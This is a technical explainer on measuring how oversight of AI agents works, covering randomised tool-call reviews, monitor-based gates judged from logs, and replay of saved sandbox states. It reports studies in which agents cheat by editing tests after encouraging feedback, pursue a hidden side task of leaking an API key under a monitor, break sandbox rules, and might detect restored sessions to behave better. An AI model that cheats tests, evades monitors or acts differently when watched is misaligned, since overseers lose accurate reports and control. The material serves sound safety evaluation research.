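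In the cancellation example, the second blip is 0.2. Among the 500 episodes with an unreviewed first cancellation, 125 had a later review, so the corrected number of successes is 325 − 125 × 0.2 = 300, or 60%. Among the 500 with a reviewed first cancellation, the corrected number is 370 − 50 × 0.2 = 360, or 72%. The difference is 12 points, as it should be. If π always reviews, the analyst instead adds 0.2 for every later review that was skipped because of the coin flip. The rates become 70% and 76%, so the first blip is 6 points.

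The coefficients solve an equation like the one in ordinary g-estimation:

Σ (A_t − e) f(H_t) × [corrected Y − c(H_t) − (A_t − e) f(H_t) · β_s] = 0,

where c(H_t) is a prediction of the corrected outcome from the history. Given the history, A_t − e averages zero, so anything that depends on the history alone drops out in large samples. The prediction c can therefore be wrong without biasing the coefficients, just as in the augmented weighting score. In practice c combines a prediction of the raw outcome with predictions of the later corrections.

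As in ordinary g-estimation, the correction depends on later coefficients, so the analyst works backwards, here one phase at a time.

The original procedure has one treatment per period, but an agent can make several proposals within a phase, for example by trying three email addresses before it finds the customer. The later proposals have the same unknown coefficients as the earlier ones. Sawarni and colleagues keep the terms for later proposals in the equation and solve for the coefficients together, which is easy because the equation is linear. Working backwards also requires that an episode never return to an earlier phase and that phases share no coefficients. In the phone experiment, phases shared some coefficients, so the researchers solved all phases together.

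Errors can build up because a mistake in a late coefficient alters the corrected outcomes for every earlier phase. Lewis and Syrgkanis prove a bound on the total error that grows exponentially with the number of periods if one treatment decision is strongly correlated with later ones, and only polynomially if that correlation is weak. Independent coin tosses help because a review now doesn't make the next toss more likely to come up "review". They don't remove the problem, because a review can still change the number and kind of proposals that follow.

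### Turning blips into the value of a policy

Once the analyst has the blips for a policy π, one formula gives its expected outcome:

V(π) = E[Y + Σ (π(H_t) − A_t) × b(H_t; π)].

Lewis and Syrgkanis attribute the result to Robins. In words, the analyst takes each episode's actual outcome, adds the blip wherever π would have assigned a review and the coin flip didn't, and subtracts it wherever the coin flip assigned a review and π wouldn't have.

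The randomised episodes had 695 successes. Under a policy of reviewing every cancellation, the 500 first reviews that the coin skipped would have added 0.06 successes each, and the 175 skipped second reviews would have added 0.2 each. Adding these 30 and 35 successes gives 760, or 76%. Under a policy of never reviewing, the successes added by the reviews that the coin assigned would be lost, at 0.12 for each of 500 first reviews and 0.2 for each of 175 second reviews. Subtracting these 60 and 35 successes gives 600, or 60%. The policy gain is the difference between the two rates, 16 percentage points.

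Histories produced by coin tosses can give the value of a policy that would have produced different histories. The proof replaces the coin with the policy one decision at a time, starting from the last. Replacing the last toss doesn't change anything before it, so the effect of the replacement can be averaged over the recorded histories. The same holds for each earlier toss, provided its blip assumes that the policy makes all later decisions. Each replacement changes the expected outcome by one term of the sum, and after all the replacements the policy makes every decision.

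The blips must therefore match the policy being evaluated. The first blip was 0.06 in one calculation and 0.12 in the other, and using 0.12 in both would have given a gain of 19 points. Sawarni and colleagues fit a separate blip model for each policy, using the same episodes every time. They also correct for all reviews in an episode, not just those in the group. If a policy reviews only cancellations, the analyst has to subtract the effects of any address-change reviews assigned by coin flip.

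### Counting episodes, not decisions

An episode with twenty reviewable calls contributes twenty scores, all based on a single outcome. If the customer gives up for reasons unrelated to any review, that one failure affects all twenty scores. Treating the scores as independent observations could make the estimate look more certain than it is.

Sawarni and colleagues instead add up the deviations from the average within each episode and calculate the standard error from how much these sums vary between episodes. For the policy gain, each episode contributes one difference between its two corrected outcomes, plus a term for the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. The same episodes produce both policy values, so taking the difference first cancels some of the noise.

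How much grouping by episode changes the standard error depends on the estimand. Because the coin tosses are independent, the scores for the blip with randomised continuation would be uncorrelated within an episode if reviews had no effect. Even in the cancellation example, where reviews have effects, the standard error is about 2.5 points whether it is calculated by decision or by episode. But the analyst can't rely on the two matching when reviews have large effects, interact with one another or change how many proposals follow. Grouping by episode is valid in all of these cases, as long as the episodes are independent.

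### When the blip model is wrong

Randomisation alone justifies the estimate of the blip with randomised continuation. The estimates of the no-treatment blip and the policy gain also require the formula f(h) · β_s to be correct, which randomisation cannot guarantee.

If the analyst in the cancellation example assumed that a review has the same effect on first and second cancellations, the estimated average no-treatment blip would be 13.3 points instead of 14.1, and the estimated policy gain would be 16.2 instead of 16. These errors are small, but more episodes wouldn't remove them.

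Qian is pessimistic about using structural nested models for micro-randomised trials, because with hundreds of decision points they have more parameters than the data can support unless the analyst makes strong assumptions, such as that only the current state matters. Qian considers these assumptions unrealistic for human behaviour, and keeps later treatments random partly to avoid them. Sawarni and colleagues accept some of them so that they can answer questions about policies. They are better placed to do this than a trial with 37 participants, since they have thousands of episodes and far fewer decision points in each. But pooling decisions into three or four phases still requires a strong assumption about how reviews work.

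One way to check the blip model is to use the same kind of model to estimate the blip with randomised continuation, where the augmented weighting score gives a reliable answer for comparison. Sawarni and colleagues find that the two nearly always agree, but this is weak evidence that the model is right. They explain that with a constant review probability, agreement is expected even if the model is wrong, because the regression then finds the best approximation to the true blips. They also note that a good fit under random continuation would not establish that the model is right for other continuations. A stronger test is to run the policy itself and compare the results, as they did for nine retail policies.

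### Withholding oversight at random

Like silent monitoring, randomised review lets some risky calls run unchecked, so it is much safer in a simulation than in live use. Arena can randomise the main model in live sessions because every user still gets a working agent, but randomising reviews removes a safeguard from some calls.

HeartSteps had a similar problem, and its designers ruled out suggestions while a participant was driving. An oversight experiment could likewise review all of the most dangerous calls and randomise whether the others are reviewed. The data would then provide no evidence on the effect of the mandatory reviews, which may be the ones a deployer most wants to know about. Researchers could still use the data to compare policies that all keep the mandatory reviews.

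Another option is to make reviews likely but not certain. The formulas allow the probability of review to depend on the history, as long as the program records that probability. Klasnja and colleagues point out that a 50–50 split gives the most statistical power, and an uneven split can greatly reduce it. If the overseer reviews 95% of calls, each unreviewed call has a weight of 20, and the experiment needs about five times as many decision points as a 50–50 split for the same precision. One call in twenty would still run unchecked.

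A safer experiment would keep the existing reviewer on every call and randomise whether a second, stricter one is added, so that no call has less oversight than before. This would estimate the effect of adding the second reviewer, which is useful for deciding whether to pay for it, but it wouldn't measure what the first reviewer prevents.

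## What the within-episode experiments found

Sawarni and colleagues ran three experiments with this design, all in simulations and all with fair coins.

| Experiment | Agent | Intervention | Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail | GPT-5 nano; Claude Haiku 5.5 | A stronger model reviews a tool call | Task success | 2,280 per agent |
| ToolSandbox | GPT-5 nano; Claude Haiku 5.5 | A stronger model reviews a tool call | Score for meeting the task's requirements | 3,096 per agent |
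| ImpossibleBench | Qwen3.5 Flash | Feedback that encourages rule-breaking, instead of a neutral note | Rule violation | 1,218 |

Unless noted, each effect below is a blip with randomised continuation, which is the effect of one intervention when coin tosses still decide the later ones.

### Reviewing a retail agent's tool calls

τ-bench Retail is the benchmark behind the simulated store. The reviewer was GPT-6 Luna. Sawarni and colleagues estimated the effect separately for reads, which only look something up, and writes, which change the store's database. They then split both into families of tools and individual tools.

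For GPT-5 nano, reviewing either reads or writes raised the success rate. Among reads, the estimates were positive for identifying the customer and looking up order details, but the interval for catalogue lookups included zero. Among writes, the intervals were above zero for cancelling an order and for changing its items, but not for changing the payment. A read can't damage the database, so reviewing one can help only by improving later steps. For example, if the agent opens the wrong customer's record, every later step may go wrong.

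For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect of reviewing a read was close to zero. But reviewing its lookups of account details had a positive effect, with an interval above zero. A deployer who saw only the average might have stopped reviewing this agent's reads and lost this apparent benefit.

An average effect near zero can also result from reviews that rescue some episodes and harm others. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts rescues and harms separately by running an agent from the same point with and without a recovery step. Deciding by coin toss whether to review identifies only the difference between the two rates. If 60% of episodes succeed with a review and 60% without one, reviews may change nothing, or they may rescue 40% of episodes and harm another 40%. Splitting the calls into finer types can reveal some of these opposing effects, but only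 if the rescues and harms fall in different types.

The coin flip determined only whether a review took place, so a deployer also can't tell from the estimates how much the reviewer's questions to customers contributed, or whether a reviewer that could only approve or refuse would do as well.

### Nine review policies, run directly

For GPT-5 nano in the retail store, Sawarni and colleagues checked the blip model behind the policy gains by running nine policies directly. Each policy reviews one kind of call and lets everything else through. Seven cover families of reads and writes, one covers calculations, and one covers handoffs. The researchers ran 456 new episodes per policy and compared each policy's gain over never reviewing with the gain the model had predicted from the randomised episodes.

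Both methods gave a positive gain for all nine policies, and their 95% intervals overlapped every time. For eight of the nine, the direct estimate fell inside the model's interval. That is about as good as one could expect, because the direct estimates also have sampling error and some would miss the interval even if the model were perfect. If the two methods were equally precise, about 83% of direct estimates would fall inside, which is seven or eight out of nine.

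The test is still fairly coarse. If about half the tasks succeed and the never-review group also has 456 episodes, each direct gain has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the model could be wrong by several points without anyone noticing. The nine predictions also come from the same randomised episodes, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Every policy in the test reviewed only one kind of call. The effect of a policy that reviews everything would depend much more on how reviews interact, which is where a simple blip model seems most likely to fail.

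Sawarni and colleagues report no such check for Claude Haiku 5.5 or for the other two experiments. Such a check probably matters more for the ToolSandbox model, whose phases share coefficients because many of its tools came up rarely. They chose this structure after looking at diagnostics from the data, and the published intervals don't include the uncertainty this choice adds.

### Reviewing calls on a simulated phone

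In ToolSandbox, the agent handles contacts, messages, reminders and settings on a simulated phone. Sawarni and colleagues took 129 scenarios, made eight versions of each and ran every version three times, for 3,096 episodes per agent. Some versions change which tools are available, and others scramble the tools' names or documentation. The score gives partial credit but falls to zero if the agent does something the benchmark counts as a failure. The reviewer couldn't see the phone's hidden state or the scoring targets, so it couldn't copy the right answer.

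Reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls in the "time and calculations" group raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. For one tool in the group, which builds a timestamp from a date and a time, the estimate was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). Sawarni and colleagues present this tool as a candidate for targeted review that the group average would have hidden.

The timestamp effect is only a candidate because the intervals don't correct for testing 49 groups of calls. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests, would widen its interval to roughly −2.7 to 16.5, which includes zero. That correction is too strict here because the groups overlap, but correcting for more than about two tests would be enough to make the interval include zero. The effect is also likely to be an overestimate, because an effect is more likely to stand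 out among 49 if chance errors have inflated it. The same caution applies to Claude Haiku 5.5's account lookups, which were one of many types of call in the retail experiment.

The two intervals also don't show that reviewing timestamps helps more than reviewing the rest of the group. They overlap between 1.2 and 3.8 points, so the true effects could be similar. To compare the two kinds of call, an analyst would have to estimate the difference between their effects and calculate an interval for that difference.

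The experiments provide very little information about reviewing rarely used tools. GPT-5 nano seldom called the tool that converts seconds into hours and minutes, and the intervals for the effect of reviewing that call run from a substantial harm to a substantial benefit. More episodes would help narrow them. Claude Haiku 5.5 never proposed the call, so its episodes contain no information about reviewing it, and estimating that effect would require tasks that give the agent a reason to use the tool.

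### Feedback that encourages cheating

The third experiment is the only one that measures rule-breaking. With its reasoning mode turned off, Qwen3.5 Flash attempted each of the 103 short programming problems from ImpossibleBench six times with the original tests and six times with contradictory ones. Of these 1,236 episodes, Sawarni and colleagues excluded 18 that had no recorded outcome.

The agent could submit code up to six times, or stop and report that the tests were inconsistent. Its instructions prohibited editing the tests. After each of the first five failed submissions, a coin flip determined whether the feedback included a neutral note or one that encouraged breaking this rule. The instructions also said that such notes could not override them. An episode counted as a violation if the agent edited a test or passed the contradictory check.

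Here a positive effect is bad, because it means more violations:

| When the note arrived | Increase in violations (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failure | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failure, with one attempt left | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than half of the tests passing | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% of the tests passing, but not all | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

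A single message in the middle of an episode can make this agent more likely to break a rule, even though its instructions take priority over the message. The estimate for agents close to passing is the best supported of the results reported with numbers, and it would remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests.

The estimates also differ more clearly by test results than by number of failed attempts. If we treat the estimates as independent, which is only roughly true, the 5.4-point gap between agents near completion and agents passing under half the tests is about 2.7 standard errors. The 6.1-point gap between the fifth failure and the first is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it could well be chance.

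Even if both contrasts are real, the randomization doesn't show what causes them, because the coin tosses determined which note the agent received, but not how many attempts it had left or how many tests its code passed. Agents leave the experiment when they solve the problem, report the tests or cheat. Since no honest solution can pass contradictory tests, problems with such tests probably make up a growing share of the episodes still running after each failure. Agents at the fifth failure may therefore respond more strongly because of the problems they face, rather than because they are running out of attempts. Likewise, an agent whose code passes nearly every test may have written correct code and be stuck on the one test that contradicts the rest.

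This matters to a designer who hopes to make agents safer by allowing them more attempts, but not to an overseer who only wants to know when an agent is most vulnerable to such messages. To find out whether more attempts make agents safer, a researcher would have to randomise how many they get.

The estimand may also explain part of the contrast. An agent that gets a neutral note after its first failure can still get harmful notes after later ones. If it fails all five times, there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one of the four later notes is harmful. The first blip therefore often compares agents that received several harmful notes with agents that received one fewer. The note after the fifth failure is the last, so its blip is the same under randomised and no-treatment continuation.

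One of the groups shows how a blip can differ from a policy gain. It contains the decision points at which the agent had already received a harmful note, so its blip is the effect of another such note. But a policy that sends a harmful note only to agents that have already had one would never send the first, so its gain is zero by definition, whatever the blip. Similarly, an overseer whose only rule is "warn again if the agent ignored an earlier warning" would never warn at all, even if second warnings work very well.

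### Evidence on preventing unsafe actions

None of the three experiments measures whether oversight prevents unsafe actions. In the retail and phone experiments, the outcome is how well the agent did its task. A retail episode counts as a failure whether the agent cancelled the wrong order or never got to a harmless request. Sawarni and colleagues suggest that estimates like theirs could support "safety leaderboards" of risky agent actions. With task success as the outcome, such a leaderboard would rank calls by how much review improves task performance, and the highest-ranked calls might not be the most dangerous.

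The coding experiment measures a safety outcome, but it tests a harmful message. Its result does not imply that a warning after the fifth failure would prevent 9.4 violations per 100 episodes. If an agent seldom cheats after a neutral note, encouragement could increase cheating a lot, but a warning could reduce it only a little. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compares agents with and without a safety warning in the prompt. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour in most models, but the Claude models improved little because their rates were already low.

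The best recent evidence that intervening during an episode can prevent harm comes from a comparison of whole monitoring policies. Shan and colleagues gave agents a harmful side task, such as leaking an API key while emailing meeting agendas. Agents that expected a monitor but never heard from it completed the side task in 46.0% of episodes. When the monitor questioned them about what they had done, the rate fell to 20.7%, a reduction of 25.3 percentage points (95% interval 8.7 to 42.7). Generic questions barely helped, with a completion rate of 44.4%. Because the monitor chose when to ask, we can't tell from this comparison which questions mattered or when they worked best.

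*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) randomises within episodes. Before each action, a larger model takes over with a fixed probability, for that action only. But the random takeovers are only a baseline for a policy that calls in the larger model when the agent gets stuck in a loop, and the outcome is again task success. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomised warnings, refusals or questions within episodes and measured their effect on unsafe actions.

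The existing results may also not apply to the agents companies now deploy. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that they tested relatively small models on benchmarks that leading models may already have saturated. In the two review experiments, a stronger model corrected a weaker one. A frontier agent makes fewer mistakes for a reviewer to catch, and a reviewer that is no better than the agent may introduce new ones.

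The formula from Vasudev and colleagues implies that intervening raises the success rate only if the agent would otherwise fail more than d/(r + d) of its tasks, where r is again the share of failures rescued and d the share of successes ruined. With their pilot figures, that threshold is 82%, so a better agent with the same r and d could easily do worse with the intervention than without it. A good reviewer probably has a much lower d than their critic did, but the value of review can still fall, and even turn negative, as agents improve.

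The coding agent's episodes were also shorter, with at most six actions, whereas sessions on Arena average about 16.5 tool calls. In one week, more than 3,400 Arena sessions ran very long chains of calls. The experiments' decision points were also easy for a program to recognise, since each was a proposed tool call or a failed submission. Sawarni and colleagues point out that an overseer may prefer to step in when an agent contradicts itself or sounds more confident than it should. Another model would have to detect those moments, and the experiment would then estimate the effect of intervening whenever that model flags one.

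The coding experiment could test warnings by replacing the harmful note with a reminder of the rule, but it would probably need more episodes. The estimate after the first failure has a margin of error of about 2.75 percentage points, which is too wide to detect the effect of a warning that prevents one violation in 100 episodes. Reducing that margin to one point would take more than 9,000 episodes if outcomes varied as much as they did in this experiment.

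## Judging a new gate from existing logs

An experiment with thousands of episodes is expensive, and if the agents work for real users, it exposes those users to the risk under study. A company that wants a stricter gate on its agent usually has logs of the agent's past work, so it makes sense to see first what it can learn from them. The logs don't show how the agent would have reacted to being blocked, but that doesn't matter if the gate leaves the agent no chance to react.

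Lending has a similar divide. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls helping a company that wanted to use a predictive model for decisions its loan officers were making. When the officers had approved a loan the model would have refused, the company could look up whether the borrower defaulted. When the officers had refused a loan the model would have approved, there was no repayment to look up. The company could therefore use its records to test a stricter rule, but not a looser one.

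Agents complicate this because a refused agent, unlike a refused borrower, may continue the same episode. Zhao and colleagues work out what logs recorded under one gate imply about another. In their logs, a monitor scores each proposed tool call for risk, but the gate runs every call regardless of its score. They consider replacing this gate with either a *stopping gate*, which ends the episode at the first call that scores above a threshold, or a *retry gate*, which refuses such a call and lets the agent try something else.

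### The first departure from the log

Suppose an agent made four tool calls, which the monitor scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the company is considering a threshold of 0.94. The old gate allowed all four calls. The new gate would also have allowed the first two, so the episode would have begun the same way. But it would have blocked the third call, so everything in the log after that point is a consequence of a call that would not have run under the new gate.

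Zhao and colleagues look for this first departure in every logged episode and sort the episodes into three groups:

- *Agree*: no score exceeds the threshold. The new gate would have changed nothing, so the logged outcome stands.
- *Stop*: a stopping gate ends the episode at the departure. The company declares in advance how to count this. In the study, a stopped episode is a failed task, any harm before the stop still counts, and no harm follows.
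- *Continue*: a retry gate refuses the call and the agent goes on in a way the log doesn't contain.

The harm rate under the new gate is then

P_new(harm) = P_old(harm, agree) + P_old(harm before the stop, stop) + P_new(harm, continue).

The agree and stop terms involve only the old system, so the analyst can read them from the log. Both terms come from the g-formula. The probability of an episode is a product of factors for the agent proposing each call given the history, the monitor giving the call its score, the gate running it, and the tool returning its result. To evaluate a new gate, the g-formula replaces the gate's factors and keeps the rest. The old gate ran every call, so its factors are all 1. The new gate's factor is also 1 for every call at or below the threshold. If an episode has no calls above the threshold, its probability is therefore the same under both gates. Otherwise,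 the two products match up to the first call above the threshold.

This argument requires that the company change nothing except the gate. If it also updates the model or a tool, other factors in the product change too. The agent also must not know about the new gate in advance. The gate in the earlier trial was announced, which is why it stopped more episodes than predicted from the logs. Finally, the analyst must be able to run both rules on the recorded inputs. This is easy for a threshold on a recorded score, but a human reviewer can't decide an old case again as if for the first time.

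### Why a log without stops is enough for a stopping gate

An analyst can know what follows a stop without any stopped episodes in the logs, because the agent does nothing more after a stop. The old gate never stopped an episode, so positivity appears to fail, and inverse probability weighting would have no stopped episodes to weight. But positivity matters only when the analyst has to learn from the data what follows a choice.

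Medical researchers use a related method to compare treatment strategies. *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight* (2026) explains it using a comparison of two and five years of breast cancer treatment. The analyst copies each patient's record into both groups and cuts off each copy when the patient departs from that group's strategy. The remaining copies usually have to be reweighted, because patients who depart may differ from those who don't. A stopping gate needs no reweighting, because the company has already declared what a cut-off episode counts as.

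In three settings, Zhao and colleagues compared the harm rates they calculated from logs with those of a live stopping gate:

| Setting | From the log | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks, smaller agent | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Command-line tasks, stronger agent | About 23% | About 22.5% |
| Airline bookings | 46.3% | 46.2% |

All three pairs match within the margin of 3 percentage points that the researchers set beforehand. A match within that margin means little for the smaller agent, because its live harm rate was only 3%. The airline result is more informative, because the gate's reduction in harm was 4.9 points when estimated from the log and 5.0 points live.

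The live comparison doesn't test the assumption that a stop prevents all later harm, because the live episodes ended at the stop too. In the smaller agent's log, the gate would have stopped 37.2% of episodes before any harm. If a fraction p of these led to harm afterwards, for example because the user restarted the task, the harm rate would be 3.9% + 37.2% × p. It would stay below 10% only if p were under about 16%.

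A company can't use the log of a strict gate to judge a more permissive one, for the same reason that the lender couldn't test a looser rule. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise logging under the most permissive gate that is safe. A gate that runs everything gives the most informative log, but it also gives the least protection while the company is recording that log.

### What a retry gate leaves open

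After a retry gate refuses a call, the next factor in the g-formula is the probability of the agent's next proposal given a history that ends in a refusal. If the old gate never refused anything, no such history was recorded, however long the log is. Ray's proof about recordings of ungated agents is based on this lack of data.

If the old gate did sometimes refuse calls, the analyst may be able to use those cases. The log must then contain every kind of situation that the new gate would lead to, and record everything that the agent, the environment and the new gate respond to. The two gates can disagree in every episode. Suppose that each episode has one call and a coin toss, and the old gate refuses on heads while the new one refuses on tails. If harm follows 25% of refusals and 75% of permitted calls in the log, and the coin affects nothing else, the new gate will also have a harm rate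 of 50%. Real agents read long texts that rarely repeat, so matching their situations to logged ones is much harder in practice, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test it.

Without matching cases, the analyst can still calculate *worst-case bounds*. The lower bound assumes that no open episode ends in harm, and the upper bound assumes that all of them do. D'Amour describes the same calculation for loans, with the unseen borrowers either all repaying or all defaulting. Such bounds are sometimes enough to make a decision. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Alvarez and Ferrando, 2026) gives an example with two decisions and a hidden confounder, in which treating both times does better in its worst case than any of the other three fixed sequences does in its best case.

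Longer episodes tend to widen the bounds for a retry gate, because each step is another chance for the gate to depart from the log. In 600 logged episodes with a limit of 40 steps, 77% agreed with a retry gate at the first step and 57% agreed at every step. The bounds on harm widened from 1.8–3.0% to 4.3–47.3%. The stopping gate's harm rate stayed at 4.3% from the fifteenth step on, or 6.7% if every episode with an unknown outcome was harmful.

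### Rerunning only the blocked episodes

The main study used Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, for command-line tasks in a sandbox. Harm meant breaking any of four rules, which banned network access, changes to files outside two folders, destructive commands outside those folders, and attempts to gain extra privileges. With a gate that let every call run, the agent broke a rule in 34.5% of 7,200 episodes.

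Zhao and colleagues considered two retry gates that each allowed two retries. The gate with the higher threshold would have refused a call in 14% of the logged episodes, and the gate with the lower threshold would have done so in 41%. They decided in advance to approve a gate if they could be 95% confident that its harm rate was at most 25%, and equally confident that its task success rate was at least 37%.

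Based on the log alone, the rate of harm could be anywhere from 24.4% to 34.5% with the high-threshold gate, and from 10.0% to 45.1% with the low-threshold gate. Both ranges include the 25% ceiling, so the log wasn't enough to decide on either gate. The low-threshold gate could even make harm more common, if the agent broke a rule whenever a refusal left it another step.

To narrow these ranges, the researchers reran only the parts of episodes that the log left open. While recording the log, their program had saved a copy of the sandbox before every high-scoring call. For each blocked episode, they did the following:

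1. Restore the sandbox to its state just before the first call that the new gate would refuse.
2. Rebuild the agent's context from the logged messages.
3. Refuse the call.
4. Let the agent continue with the retry gate in place, and record whether it breaks a rule.

The low-threshold gate's decisions matched the log throughout 4,271 of the 7,200 episodes, and 387 of these involved harm. In the other 2,929, the gate would have refused a call. The first refusal came at the last permitted step in 92 of them, which left the agent no chance to retry, and harm had already occurred in 23 of those 92. In the remaining 2,837, harm occurred in 730, either before the refusal or during the rerun. The estimated harm rate is (387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200 = 15.8%.

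The researchers fixed their predictions before reading the results of live runs with both gates. They also tried three shortcuts that use only the log:

| Method | High-threshold gate | Low-threshold gate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Reruns of blocked episodes | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Treat each refusal as a stop | 24.5% | 10.0% |
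| Ignore the gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Delete blocked calls, keep the rest | 31.1% | 19.0% |

The reruns estimated harm to within a percentage point of the live rate for both gates. Like the live runs, they led to approving the low-threshold gate and rejecting the high-threshold one. Treating refusals as stops led to the wrong decision for both gates. This method put harm at 24.5% for the high-threshold gate, just under the ceiling, so that gate was approved. It also counted so many episodes as failures that the low-threshold gate missed the success requirement and was rejected.

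This shortcut understates harm because it leaves out everything the agent does after the refusal. When the gate refused a call before any harm had occurred, the agent went on to break a rule in about one in six episodes with the low-threshold gate and about one in three with the high-threshold gate. The rates probably differ because the high-threshold gate refuses only the riskiest calls, which tend to occur in the riskiest episodes.

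Zhao and colleagues also tested reruns with a smaller command-line agent and an airline booking agent. The rerun estimate of harm was 2.9% for the command-line agent, compared with 3.0% live, and 49.75% for the booking agent, compared with 49.83% live. In all four comparisons, live harm was slightly higher than the rerun estimate, and for both main gates the 90% interval for the gap excludes zero. Reruns therefore seem to understate harm slightly, which is more dangerous than overstating it. The gap was at most 0.8 points, so it would matter only for a gate very close to the ceiling.

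The cause of the gap is unclear. The researchers checked that they had restored the files correctly, but not everything else that might affect an agent. In an earlier version of the method, all ten attempts to restore a state from the middle of an episode failed the file check. Also, none of the agents were trying to evade oversight. An agent that was might notice signs of a restored session and behave better in it.

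### When reruns save work

Rerunning the blocked episodes for both gates took 31,706 agent calls, or 15% of the 204,875 calls in the live runs. This excludes the 102,779 calls used to produce the log. If the company had to produce the log just for this purpose, the total would be 66% of the calls in the live runs.

The live runs were also larger than necessary. Zhao and colleagues drew random subsets of them afterwards and found that 2,232 live episodes per gate would have led to both decisions at least 90% of the time. A live test of that size takes twice as many calls as the reruns, but fewer than half as many as the reruns and the log together. So the reruns save calls if the log already exists, or if the company will use it to judge many gates. The reruns also happen in a sandbox, so nobody has to accept the risk that a gate turns out to be unsafe.

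Reruns can require fewer episodes than a live test because only the open episodes are uncertain. For the low-threshold gate, the log established harm in 10.0% of episodes and left 35.1% open. Total harm would reach the 25% ceiling only if the harm rate in the open episodes were (25 − 10.0) / 35.1 = 42.7%. The actual rate in those episodes was 16.6%. Distinguishing 16.6% from 42.7% takes far fewer observations than distinguishing the total harm rate of 15.8% from 25%, as a live test would have to do.

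Zhao and colleagues prove that the average number of reruns must be at least

kl(1 − β, α) / kl(p, p̄),

where α is the accepted chance of approving an unsafe gate, β is the accepted chance of failing to approve this safe one, p is the harm rate in the open episodes, and p̄ is the rate at which total harm would reach the ceiling. The function kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)) measures how easily data can distinguish two rates. With α and β at 5%, the minimum for the low-threshold gate is about 17 reruns. The corresponding minimum for a live test is about 107 episodes. Both figures ignore the success requirement, and the figure for reruns also treats the log's proportions as exact, so a real test would need more.

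Imperfect restoration reduces this advantage. If the harm rate after restoring could differ from the live rate by up to γ, the analyst has to lower p̄ by γ. For the low-threshold gate, an error of 26 points would close the gap between 42.7% and 16.6%, and no number of reruns could then justify approval. For a gate with a true harm rate of 24%, an error of 3 points would be enough to rule out approval.

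A company that doesn't yet know which thresholds it will consider needs to save states only before calls that score higher than every earlier call, because a threshold gate's first refusal can only be of such a call. In the four-call episode, states saved before the second call (0.20) and the third (0.97) cover every threshold from 0.10 upwards. The fourth call scores 0.30, so any gate strict enough to refuse it would already have refused the third. Applying this rule in the main study would have cut the number of saved states needed to estimate harm from 16,456 to 6,332, and the storage from 441 to 173 gigabytes.

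### Recording when harm occurred

Suppose the log of the four-call episode records that harm occurred, but not when. A gate that stops the episode at the third call would prevent harm caused by the fourth call, but not harm caused by the second. The log is the same in both cases, so the analyst can't tell how much harm the gate would prevent, and more episodes with the same missing detail wouldn't help.

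Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of not knowing when harm occurred, using a log of 300 episodes from the smaller agent. With the timing, they counted 12 episodes as harmful under the stopping gate and could certify with 95% confidence that the harm rate was at most 6.4%. Without it, they had to count 37 episodes as possibly harmful, and the upper bound rose to 15.9%. The same agent therefore looks up to two and a half times as dangerous if its developer didn't log when each violation occurred. In a second log of 1,000 episodes, the upper bound was 5.1% with the timing and 11.1% without it.

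In general, to judge a new gate from existing logs, any two episodes with identical records must count the same under that gate. A company therefore doesn't need to log the old gate's decisions, since it can work them out from the scores. It may not even need to log the scores if it can rerun the monitor and get the same results, as the researchers did for all 3,589 scores they tried. In the airline setting, the tool calls fully determine the state of the booking database, so the researchers recovered the timing of harm in all 1,200 episodes by running their checker on the logged calls.

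### New models and shared workspaces

A new model is a much larger change than a new gate, because it can depart from the log at any step. Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the inputs and random seeds of 99 logged episodes, and it reproduced none of them. The original model reproduced all 99 with the same low-level software, but only 2 after a change to the code that performs its calculations.

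*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) reports similar divergence when a different model took over partway through an episode. The agents were fixing bugs from real software projects. At an early point in each episode, Gonuguntla restored the agent's state and let either the same model or another one continue. When a larger model took over from a smaller one, its first action differed from the log in 74% of cases, compared with 35% when the smaller model continued. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, the figure was 77%, compared with 6% when the larger model continued. On average, the new model matched only the first 3% to 8% of the remaining logged steps before diverging.

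These results show that old logs can't establish a new model's harm rate. They don't show that the rate has changed, because two models can type different commands and break the rules equally often. Gonuguntla tried to predict the outcome of each swap from logs in which the second model had worked alone. The predictions were wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the result was a success. There were only five such cases because the agents fixed at most 3% of the bugs.

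With no logged episodes left to rely on, a company has to run the new model from the start or simulate the run. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) propose training a separate model on old logs to imitate the environment, then letting the new agent act in that simulation. This avoids real tool calls, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the simulation matches the real environment. A rerun uses the real tools and depends on restoring their state correctly.

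Logs can also be misleading when agents share a workspace. Zhao and colleagues had one agent start a task and a second agent continue from the files it left behind. The second agent broke a rule in 11.5% of these relays, but in 17.8% of episodes when it did the same tasks from a clean start. When it started from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace, the rate was about 11.8%. Testing the agents separately would also not have shown how often both break a rule in the same relay. This happened in 8.5% of relays, more than four times the 2% expected from their individual rates if their failures were independent.

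## Replaying episodes from a saved point

With many agents, a researcher can rerun a task from the same point with and without an intervention, which a doctor can't do with a patient. If a program saves the agent's context and sandbox just before a decision point, the researcher can restore them many times, add a warning in half of the runs, and compare how the runs end. The reruns of blocked episodes used this method, which also works for other interventions.

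Replay lets a researcher measure the blip effect at a single history without averaging over groups or fitting a blip model, because they can produce as many runs from that history as their budget allows. The researcher also decides which runs get the warning, so nothing that happened before the saved point can confound the comparison.

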